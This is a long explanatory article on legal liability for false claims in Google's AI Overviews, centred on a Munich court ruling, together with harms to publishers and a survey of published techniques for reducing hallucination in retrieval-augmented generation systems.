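German law distinguishes between someone who infringes a right directly and someone who only contributes to the infringement. A search engine that lists other people's pages is normally a contributor, and has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should cover AI Overviews because the links show readers that the information comes from other websites.

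The Munich court disagreed and treated the statements as Google's own, because Google had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms. The overview had also reworded material from those websites, arranged it under its own headings and added claims that none of the linked pages made.

In earlier rulings, judges had been lenient with search engines, partly because a search engine cannot check whether everyone else's pages are lawful. But Google can compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone. Xu and colleagues automated the same kind of comparison for their audit, which suggests it is feasible on a large scale, though their software could not read every page. The judges in the earlier rulings also reasoned that people need search engines to find their way around the web, but the court said that ordinary links already meet that need, so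 overviews are a convenience.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared these users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A newspaper is liable for a headline that makes a complete claim, even if the reader could have learned more inside. The Pew browsing records support the comparison, since people rarely clicked on a cited source.

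The court also worried that the publishers might otherwise have no remedy. They could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims, and Google would have had to act only if the violation was obvious.

Some of the other accusations, such as ignoring written enquiries, may have come from customer reviews. Google was liable for those too, because it had presented unidentified people's complaints as its own statements and could not show that they were true. An overview can therefore be unlawful even when a retrieved page contains a similar claim, and a check against the sources would miss this kind of error.

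The ruling has limits as a precedent. It came from interim proceedings, in which the court could treat the supposed link between the companies as false based on a sworn statement that Google did not specifically rebut. The court also did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained.

### The remedy and the appeal

The court prohibited Google from repeating eight statements about the publishing house and seven about the subsidiary. It refused to ban one other statement because it had never appeared in the overviews. It also refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a particular company, because the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it and the publishers had not shown it to be false.

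Each breach of the order can cost Google up to €250,000. The publishers had asked for an order to stop, so they received no damages, but Google must pay 80% of the court costs and of the publishers' legal fees.

Google had argued that no order was needed because the text no longer appeared. The court replied that overviews vary and the accusations could return. That concern is realistic, since repeated searches in the trending-search audit almost never produced identical text. The same variation makes it hard for a victim to prove what an overview said, though the publishers had saved copies.

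*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google announced its appeal on 12 June. The company called the errors specific and narrow, and said that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate. High overall accuracy would not answer the publishers' complaint, because searches for their name had returned the accusations at least three times in three weeks.

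### A different view in Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, rejected a perfume company's claim that Google was using the company's trademarks to promote imitations. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode had answered questions about "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate well-known brands, by naming such perfumes and linking to their sellers.

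| | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| What is an AI Overview? | Google's own statement | A new format for search results |
| Who determines its content? | Google, through its algorithms | Mainly the websites whose information matches the question |
| What do the links show? | Where readers could check, which does not excuse a false claim | That Google is summarising other people's pages |

*KI Flash* (2026), from the law firm SKW Schwarz, compares the two decisions and argues that they do not necessarily conflict. The perfume answers largely stayed within the search results, while the Munich overview added claims that were not in them. The Berlin case also depended on a narrower question of trademark law, whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication, rather than on whether the answers were false.

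The outcomes are compatible, but the courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Munich court attributed the text to Google because Google influences the algorithms, whereas the Berlin court found that Google has no decisive influence on the content. The Berlin court also said that users would understand an overview that did not expressly refer to its sources as a summary of search results. If a higher court adopted the Berlin court's view in a defamation case, people would have much less protection against invented claims.

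In an earlier German case, plastic surgeons objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement. A Frankfurt court dismissed their application on 10 September 2025 because the text was not false when read as a whole. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*, the judges still thought that a false overview could break competition law.

### Cancelled contracts and a cancelled concert

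Two North American lawsuits describe more concrete losses than the Munich case. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. The company says customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the government had never sued the company. The former customers gave Google's answer as their reason for cancelling, which is unusually good evidence that it caused the lost sales, if the court accepts it.

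The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario, Canada, over an AI Overview that falsely identified him as a sex offender. The broadcaster CKOM reported that a First Nation near Halifax confronted him with the summary, cancelled his concert and later apologised publicly. The apology supports his account that the accusation was false, but a court would still have to decide whether Google is liable.

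Both cases involve AI Overviews, which retrieve web pages. The American activist Robby Starbuck is also suing Google over Bard, its earlier chatbot, but it is less clear whether retrieval played any part in the output he complains about. He says that Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault, among other claims. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the case to continue but did not find Google liable (Claims Journal, 2026).

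Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and cites the chatbot's account as evidence. The judge declined to dismiss this theory before the two sides had exchanged evidence. But a chatbot's statement about its programming is weak evidence, because a model can also generate false explanations of itself.

*Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) describes a separate criminal case. The FBI alleges that two men defrauded at least 26 women of about $1.3 million, and that search engines and AI tools sometimes confirmed one man's false identity when victims checked it.

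### Health, law and public services

Dangerous health answers are easier to document than injuries to patients. Toniolo (2026) recalls in *Affidarsi ai risultati dell’IA per le ricerche su Google* that soon after their launch in 2024, AI Overviews suggested putting glue in pizza sauce and repeated advice to eat a small rock every day. These answers seem to have drawn on Reddit comments or articles from the satirical site *The Onion*. If so, the bad advice came from retrieved text, and the generator presented a joke as serious advice.

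The September 2026 medical audit found inaccurate or harmful claims in more than a fifth of the overviews it checked for them. But the questions came from a test set rather than from patients. To estimate injuries from that figure, researchers would also need to know how often people believe such claims, act on them and are harmed as a result.

In law, the best-known incidents involve lawyers whose court filings cited decisions that did not exist. Many of those citations came from chatbots that may not have retrieved any documents, so they are weak evidence about RAG. The legal research tools that Magesh and Surani tested in 2024 did retrieve documents and still hallucinated. The study measured errors in the tools' answers but did not track whether those errors reached a court.

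On public services, Full Fact's audit found outdated policies, as well as rules applied to the wrong part of the United Kingdom. Some errors about public services, such as wrong pool hours, would only be inconvenient, but a resident who relied on the wrong deadline for a benefit claim could lose money. The audit recorded the errors but no such losses.

### Which laws apply?

The Munich court based its decision on German law protecting a company's reputation, which lets courts order a defendant to stop even if fault has not been proven. It also considered three EU laws, but none of them determined the outcome.

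- **The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)** protects only natural persons, so the publishers could not rely on it. A person in MacIsaac's position might be able to.
- **The AI Act** did not displace German law. To the extent that it already applied, the court found that it offered those affected only a complaint to a supervisory authority, in addition to their existing remedies. The court did use the Act's definition of a provider when it attributed the overview to Google.
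- **The Digital Services Act** limits the liability of companies that store other people's content. It did not protect Google, because the overview was Google's own content, and it would still have allowed a court to order Google to stop.

In the United States, people who sue over false AI answers also rely mainly on ordinary defamation law. The main uncertainty is how Section 230 applies, a federal law that bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) describes a long debate over how the law applies to social media feeds, which select other people's posts. An AI Overview goes beyond selecting content because it writes new text.

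Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that Section 230 does not cover text generated by chatbots, and says no court had explicitly extended it to generative AI. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter say platforms may lose Section 230 protection for advertisements that their own AI tools generate if other courts follow *Bouck v. Meta*, a March 2026 ruling by a federal court in California.

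American and German courts therefore face a similar question about who provided the information. Unsupported claims are the hardest for a company to attribute to someone else, because they may have no other author. Most such claims would not harm anyone's reputation.

Defamation law is much less suited to bias. The Munich court let the publishers sue because the overviews named them, but an answer system that consistently describes women or an ethnic group less favourably may never make a false statement about an identifiable person. None of the rulings here addresses whether an operator is liable for such discrimination.

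Readers are in a weak position too. The claimants in these cases are people or companies described in an answer, or businesses whose trade it might affect. A reader who followed a false answer about swimming lessons or medicine could not use the same arguments, because the answer did not damage their reputation. They may also never learn that the answer was wrong.

### What publishers have lost

Publishers can lose readers even when an overview is accurate, because people who read the summary may not open the article. In the experiment that hid AI Overviews from some users, those who saw them clicked 38% fewer ordinary results. Xu and colleagues collect several estimates of the effect on websites, and Toniolo reports another from the software company Authoritas.

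| Evidence | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Study of English Wikipedia | About 15% less traffic to articles exposed to AI Overviews |
| Survey of premium publishers, mid-2025 | Median fall of 10% in visits from Google search, compared with a year earlier |
| Authoritas, 2025 | Up to about 79% of traffic, for a formerly top-ranked site that now appears below an overview |
| Stereogum, a music site | 70% of advertising revenue |
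| The Planet D, a travel blog | 90% of traffic, after which it closed |

The Wikipedia study provides the best evidence of cause in the table because its design was close to an experiment. The survey covered only eight weeks and could include losses with other causes. In the last two cases, the evidence of cause is the timing or the owner's explanation.

A rough calculation helps to judge the larger figures. If g is the share of a site's visits that come from Google, a is the share of those visits that come from searches where an overview now appears, and c is the reduction in clicks on those searches, then

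$$\text{share of visits lost} = g \times a \times c$$

If half of a site's visits come from Google and 40% of those come from affected searches, the experiment's 38% reduction would lower its total visits by about 8% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.38). Even if all its visits came from affected searches, it would lose only 38%. A 90% fall would therefore require either a much stronger effect on that site than the average or an additional cause.

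Websites that lose visits often lose income. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited carried display advertising, which earns nothing if nobody opens the page. Google's own advertisements still appeared beside the overviews, and sometimes above them. Google disputes the Pew Research Center's evidence on clicks, although the later experiment is consistent with it.

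Toniolo reports that in October 2025 the Italian newspaper publishers' federation called AI Overviews a "traffic killer" and asked Italy's communications authority, Agcom, to investigate. The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority have also examined the feature, and US courts have acknowledged harm to publishers in antitrust proceedings, according to Xu and colleagues.

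### Fewer human-written sources

If these losses continue, they could reduce the supply of pages that answer systems depend on. Suppose a local newspaper partly funds a reporter at council meetings from the advertising beside the articles. An overview summarises each article, fewer residents open the articles themselves, and the newspaper eventually stops covering the council. The loss of readers has then created a data void, so when someone later asks whether the council is selling the pool, the retriever finds an old article, the council's own press release or a blogger's rumour.

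Machine-written pages could fill part of the gap because they are so cheap to produce that a few visits can pay for them. But they can only rephrase existing reports, so they can't cover a meeting that no reporter attended. A newspaper might instead survive by charging readers for access, but answer systems might then be unable to retrieve its articles.

Wikipedia carries no advertising, but if it has fewer visitors, it may attract fewer of the volunteers who write and correct it. That would directly affect the many RAG systems that search Wikipedia.

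The closure of one travel blog, The Planet D, is little evidence of a general decline in human-written sources. The traffic studies counted visits, not new articles. Researchers could test for a decline by comparing the amount of original reporting that websites publish before and after overviews begin to appear for their subjects, using subjects that rarely trigger overviews as a control.

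## What reduces hallucination in these systems?

Developers can check the retrieved passages before the generator writes, change how it writes, withhold doubtful answers, or check the claims afterwards. Methods of each kind have reduced errors in tests, but they take more computing time or leave some questions unanswered. They work much better against missing or ignored evidence than against a false page that nothing else contradicts.

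### Grading the passages first

Corrective RAG puts a small grading model between the retriever and the generator. In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained a 0.77-billion-parameter model to score each passage's relevance to the question. Two thresholds on this score determine what the system does next.

- If at least one passage scores above the upper threshold, the software cuts the retrieved passages into strips of a few sentences and drops the irrelevant ones.
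- If every passage scores below the lower threshold, it discards them all, turns the question into keywords and searches the web.
- In all other cases, it combines the filtered passages with web results.

On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people, places and works, this raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 50.5% with ordinary RAG to 54.9%. When Yan and colleagues gave ordinary RAG the web results without grading, it reached 52.2%, so the extra pages account for less than half of the gain. Filtering seems to matter more. When they left it out, accuracy fell to 49.8%, slightly below the 50.5% of ordinary RAG.

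Average running time rose from 0.36 to 0.51 seconds per question. These figures exclude retrieval and data processing, so an operator would have to add the time and price of any web search. Web pages can also be unreliable or biased, so Yan and colleagues gave preference to sites such as Wikipedia.

In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt corrective RAG with free components, using Phi-3-mini as the generator and Wikipedia in place of Google. The rebuilt system answered 54.4% of 1,385 PopQA questions correctly, compared with 51.4% for ordinary RAG. On multiple-choice science questions the difference was only 0.4 points (85.2% versus 84.8%), perhaps because the generator could answer most of them from what it had learned in training.

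The reproduction supports the filtering but not the web search. The 54.4% comes from a version that did no further searching, and adding Wikipedia pages lowered it to 53.2%. Yalavarthi reports that those pages raised accuracy on questions in the middle category from 19.3% to 23.0%, but does not explain why overall accuracy fell. The evidence for filtering is modest because it comes from a single run, and because the ordinary system received only the top passage while the corrected one could use strips from several.

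Yalavarthi also examined which words influenced the grader's scores in nine examples, and found that the grader mostly matched names. In a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of his Wikipedia article and lowered the score of a page about cell biology. A correct page about who directed *Titanic* scored poorly, probably because film titles were rare in the grader's training data. For questions about religion, the grader usually approved the passages, but only 5% of the answers were right.

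A grader like this could easily approve the council's old leaflet, because it names the pool and gives a Sunday time. Nothing would then trigger a search for the current timetable.

### Training the generator to check itself

*Self-RAG* (2023) moved the grading into the generator by training a language model to write special markers in its text. The markers indicate whether to retrieve documents, whether a passage is relevant, and whether it supports the generated text fully, partly or not at all. The system can then write continuations from several passages in parallel and use the markers to choose among them.

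According to *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), the system was trained on more than 150,000 examples after a separate critic model had inserted the markers into them. Once trained, it retrieves up to ten passages per question.

Yan and colleagues compared this self-checking method with ordinary RAG on the same specially trained Llama 2 model. Self-checking raised accuracy only from 52.8% to 54.9% on PopQA, but from 39.0% to 72.4% on true-or-false health claims. The average time per question roughly doubled, from 0.36 to 0.74 seconds. With an ordinary Llama 2 model that had not been trained to use the method's markers, the method scored 29.0% on PopQA, far below ordinary RAG. An operator who switches to a newer generator therefore has to repeat the training.

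Self-RAG is now mainly of historical interest, but developers still train models to examine evidence before they answer. In *VisRAG2.0*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that reads images of document pages, including charts and slides, to write down the relevant evidence from each page, then reason from those notes and answer. One reward applied only to the notes and another only to the reasoning and answer, so that a lucky answer would not reinforce bad notes. On average, the model was about 19% more accurate than it was without this training.

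The training set included questions that the retrieved pages didn't answer, and the test counted a refusal as correct for such questions. The method needed 64,000 training examples, with reasoning written by a model about ten times larger than the one being trained. The researchers filtered out examples with wrong answers or wrong page references, but inspected only 100 by hand. The smaller model could have learned errors that passed the filter.

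Published gains for self-checking methods can also be hard to reproduce exactly. *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) retested one such method, MetaRAG, and mostly obtained lower scores than the original paper, although the relative trends held. Several comparison methods scored higher than originally reported, possibly because GPT-3.5 had since changed.

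### Boosting what the documents add

*Grounded Decoding* (2026) points out that training takes extra data and computing power and makes a system harder to adapt later. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and alter how the software picks each word, a step called *decoding*.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word y twice, once with the retrieved text and once without it. The software then favours words that the text made more likely:

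$$p(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{with}}(y)\left[\frac{p_{\text{with}}(y)}{p_{\text{without}}(y)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

The number α sets the strength of the boost, and zero gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose the generator learned the pool's old opening time in training, and the retriever finds the current timetable. In this invented example, only two times are possible and α is 1.

| Next word | Probability without the timetable | With the timetable | After the boost |
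|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 55% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 45% | 86% |

The timetable made "10" four and a half times as likely, but without the boost another answer would still have been more likely. If the retriever had found the old leaflet instead, the same formula would have boosted the wrong time.

In the original tests, context-aware decoding raised a factuality score by 14.3% for summaries written by LLaMA, an early open model. Later versions vary the strength of the adjustment from word to word. One of them, AdaCAD, bases it on how much the model's word probabilities with and without the context differ, as *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains.

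The newest comparison, *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), shows that a stronger boost can damage answers that were already right. It tested six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on ordinary passages, which contained the real answer, and altered passages, which supported a different one. On altered passages, a model scored only if it gave the passage's answer. The table shows the change in score, in points, compared with ordinary decoding.

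| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer only from the passage | +2.2 | 0.0 | 1.03 times |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 | 1.18 times |
| Context-aware decoding | +7.8 | −2.1 | 1.18 times |
| Instruction plus context-aware decoding | +9.6 | −3.6 | 1.21 times |
| Accept-or-Repair | +12.5 | +2.3 | 1.71 times |

One question was how many games in a row a university basketball team had won. The passage mentioned the "two longest winning streaks" and then gave the longest as 111 wins. Ordinary decoding produced the right answer, 111, but context-aware decoding changed it to "two".

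Lee and colleagues' Accept-or-Repair method avoids most of this damage by keeping the model's ordinary answer if it appears in the passage. Otherwise, it tries up to two replacements using boosted decoding. It rejects any replacement that merely repeats the model's answer without the passage when the passage supports a different one. On ordinary passages, the method made only 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong.

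The benefit of boosting also depends on the model. Context-aware decoding lowered the combined score for both kinds of passage by 8.5 points on OLMo 2 13B and by 3.7 points on Yi 1.5 9B, while Accept-or-Repair raised it by 6.4 and 7.4 points, respectively. Operators should therefore test context-aware decoding on the model they plan to use.

These methods need the model's probabilities for every possible next word, which companies that sell access to a model may not provide. Accept-or-Repair also relies on matching words, which works for a date or a name but not for a long answer that paraphrases or combines passages. In tests on questions about images, *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that a simple version of the boost became much less accurate as retrieval got worse.

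The scores for altered passages measure how closely a system's answers follow the passage. One altered passage dated Ireland's independence to 1971, and the test marked the original answer, 1922, as wrong. This scoring suits a system whose documents are newer than its training data, but for a system that might retrieve false pages, a higher score could mean more false answers. Lee and colleagues warn operators to assess the reliability of their sources separately.

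### Withholding doubtful answers

A system can also decide, question by question, whether to show the answer at all. Joren and colleagues call this *selective generation*. They combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence in a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several signals into a probability:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0 + b_1 c + b_2 s)}}$$

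Here c is the confidence, and s is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise. The weights b come from questions with known answers. The software declines to answer when the result falls below a threshold, which the operator can set higher for medical questions than for questions about pool opening times.

A system's *coverage* is the share of questions it answers. In this invented example, the system would get 62 of 100 questions right if it answered them all.

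| Context and confidence | Questions | Right if answered |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, confident | 40 | 36 |
| Sufficient, unsure | 20 | 12 |
| Insufficient, confident | 20 | 10 |
| Insufficient, unsure | 20 | 4 |

If the system uses confidence alone to choose 60 questions to answer, it gets 46 right (77%). With both signals, it can choose the 60 questions in the top two rows, and it gets 48 right (80%). Answering only the questions in the top row raises accuracy to 90% but withholds 26 answers that would have been right.

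In tests with Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, adding the sufficiency label raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2–10%. The gain depended on the questions and on how many of them the system answered. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, it was more than 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions. The label did not help Gemma 27B on the harder MuSiQue questions.

The confidence estimate can be expensive. For open models, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and repeatedly asked the model whether they were correct. For commercial models, they saved money by asking for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. They labeled the context with a smaller model than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

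They also tried training models to reply "I don't know". The trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still hallucinated more often than they declined to answer. The training could make Mistral 3 decline more often, but it then gave fewer correct answers.

### The limits of telling a model to abstain

Instructing a model to abstain takes far fewer resources than adding a separate confidence model. In Setiawan's tests of small models, the instruction worked when the answer was missing but often failed when a passage contained a planted falsehood. When the evidence was good, it lowered the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%, and 45.8% of the lost answers had been right.

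Setiawan then tried two checks that use the answer the model gives without documents. The first withholds the reply if that answer disagrees with the one the model gives with documents. The second withholds it if an *entailment model*, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, finds a passage that contradicts the unaided answer. Both checks apply only when the model is fairly confident in its unaided answer.

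| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction plus comparison of the two answers | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Instruction plus entailment check | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Both checks caught most of the misleading passages but blocked far too many good answers for ordinary use. Of the questions that a model had answered correctly from good passages with the instruction alone, the answer comparison withheld answers to 49.8% and the entailment check withheld answers to 31.0%. Setiawan presents the checks as diagnostic tools rather than finished remedies.

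Both also depend on the model's parametric knowledge. Phi-4-mini declined 95% of the HotpotQA questions when it had no documents, so there was usually no unaided answer to compare. The entailment check can also fail when the unaided answer matches the planted falsehood, because the passage then seems to confirm it. Setiawan suggests comparing several retrieved passages or running a second, independent search, but did not test either. In the pool example, a second search might find the timetable that contradicts the leaflet.

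### Checking the answer claim by claim

After the generator writes an answer, software can split it into sentences or claims and compare each one with the retrieved text. If that text is a timetable giving an opening time of 10, an entailment model would label "It opens at 10" as supported, "It opens at 7" as contradicted and "It has a café" as neither. The system can then delete the café claim, rewrite it or mark it for a person to check.

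Another kind of detector uses the comparison behind context-aware decoding. If a sentence came from the documents, it should become less likely when they are taken away. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, measured this with

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(y_t \mid \text{documents}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{no documents})\Big]$$

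where n is the number of words or word parts in the sentence, and each probability also takes into account the question and the preceding words. A small gap suggests that the sentence did not depend on the documents. The model that calculates the probabilities need not be the one that wrote the answer, so this check also works on a commercial system whose internals are hidden.

Bouke compared the gap with several trained checkers on three collections. RAGTruth contains answers in which people have marked the unsupported parts, TofuEval contains meeting summaries, and RAGBench contains short answers to questions. The table shows how often each method rated a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one, where guessing would give 50%.

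| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge (14 billion parameters) | 85.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% |
| MiniCheck (trained fact-checker) | 83.1% | 78.8% | 64.7% |
| AlignScore (trained fact-checker) | 79.1% | 78.3% | 65.0% |
| General entailment model | 72.1% | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| Gap (calculated with a 14-billion-parameter model) | 74.5% | 70.0% | 60.3% |

The judge was the most accurate but used the most computing. On RAGTruth, the gap reached 71.7% when Bouke calculated it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using about one forty-seventh of the judge's computing. MiniCheck used about one twenty-eighth and came within about two points of the judge. For text like RAGTruth, MiniCheck looks like the best balance of accuracy and computing, though it depends on labelled training data and may do worse in other fields or languages.

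Every method did worst on RAGBench. One likely reason is that a model can often produce a short factual answer from parametric knowledge, so a supported sentence stays likely when the documents are removed, and the detector wrongly flags it. The detector can also miss an unsupported sentence on the same subject as the documents, because the documents make words on that subject more likely.

Even a useful detector can create a lot of unnecessary work, because most sentences are supported. Suppose it checks 1,000 claims, of which 110 are unsupported, about the rate that Xu and colleagues found in AI Overviews for trending searches. Suppose also that it catches 70% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 30% of the others. These two rates are invented, but they are similar to those of the weaker methods in the table. The detector would flag 77 unsupported claims and 267 supported ones, so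 more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false alarms. Deleting every flagged claim would remove a lot of correct text, so Bouke recommends using the detector to show a person what to check first.

Bouke also proposes sending only the flagged sentences to a stronger checker. In this example, that checker would process 344 claims instead of 1,000, and the total computing would be a little over a third of what it takes to run it on every claim. It would not check the 33 unsupported claims that the first detector missed.

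Neither detector can detect a false source. If the generator repeats the leaflet's 9 o'clock opening time, an entailment model classifies the sentence as supported, and removing the leaflet makes the sentence less likely, as it would for any supported sentence. Displaying the passage beside the claim at least lets a reader notice the leaflet's date.

### When the detector depends on the model

Some detectors examine the calculations inside the generator. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* describes one that traces each fragment of an answer back to the text it relied on. An operator chooses what share of an answer's fragments may be suspicious. On answers by Llama 2 13B, allowing up to 40% let every sound answer through, but about 27% of the answers that passed contained hallucinations. Allowing none caught more hallucinations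 but blocked some sound answers. The method is slow because it traces the calculation back through the model for every word, and it requires access to the model's parameters.

A detector that works for one generator may also fail for another. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turned each answer into a network, linking each sentence to every passage whose vector was sufficiently similar. An answer with few links should be more likely to contain hallucinations. Hallucinated answers did score slightly lower than sound ones for three Llama 2 models, but they scored higher for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B.

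GPT-4 once hallucinated in an answer about cleaning under a laptop keyboard but still got a perfect score because its wording was so close to the source passages. Fluent models may often include an unsupported detail in a sentence that otherwise follows the source, and checking for similarity of meaning is a poor way to find it.

The reversal is less certain than the example. GPT-4 hallucinated in only 4.4% of its answers, so the 146 test answers would contain about six hallucinations. The scores for the Llama models were also barely better than chance. All six generators date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently. An operator who changes generators should therefore retest the detector on the new generator's answers, including enough hallucinated ones to measure how many the detector catches.

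### Do these methods also reduce social bias?

None of these studies measured social bias, so the methods' effects on it can only be inferred from how they work. Context-aware decoding makes answers depend more on the retrieved documents and less on the model's training. That could weaken a stereotype the model learned in training if the documents are balanced, but stereotyped documents would probably make the answers more stereotyped. A claim checker would still find support for each sentence in those documents.

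Selective generation could help with questions such as "Who was the secretary?" when the text does not identify the secretary. A good sufficiency check would label that text insufficient, making the system more likely to decline than to guess from a stereotype.

Filters and thresholds could also make the system answer fewer questions about some groups. The Corrective RAG grader matched names, and it seemed to score pages poorly when they contained kinds of names that were rare in its training data. If that also happens with personal names that are common in one ethnic group, the system will discard more good pages about people in that group. Overall accuracy could still rise, so to detect the problem, researchers would have to compare how many questions the system answers about each group, and how many it gets right, before and after adding the filter.
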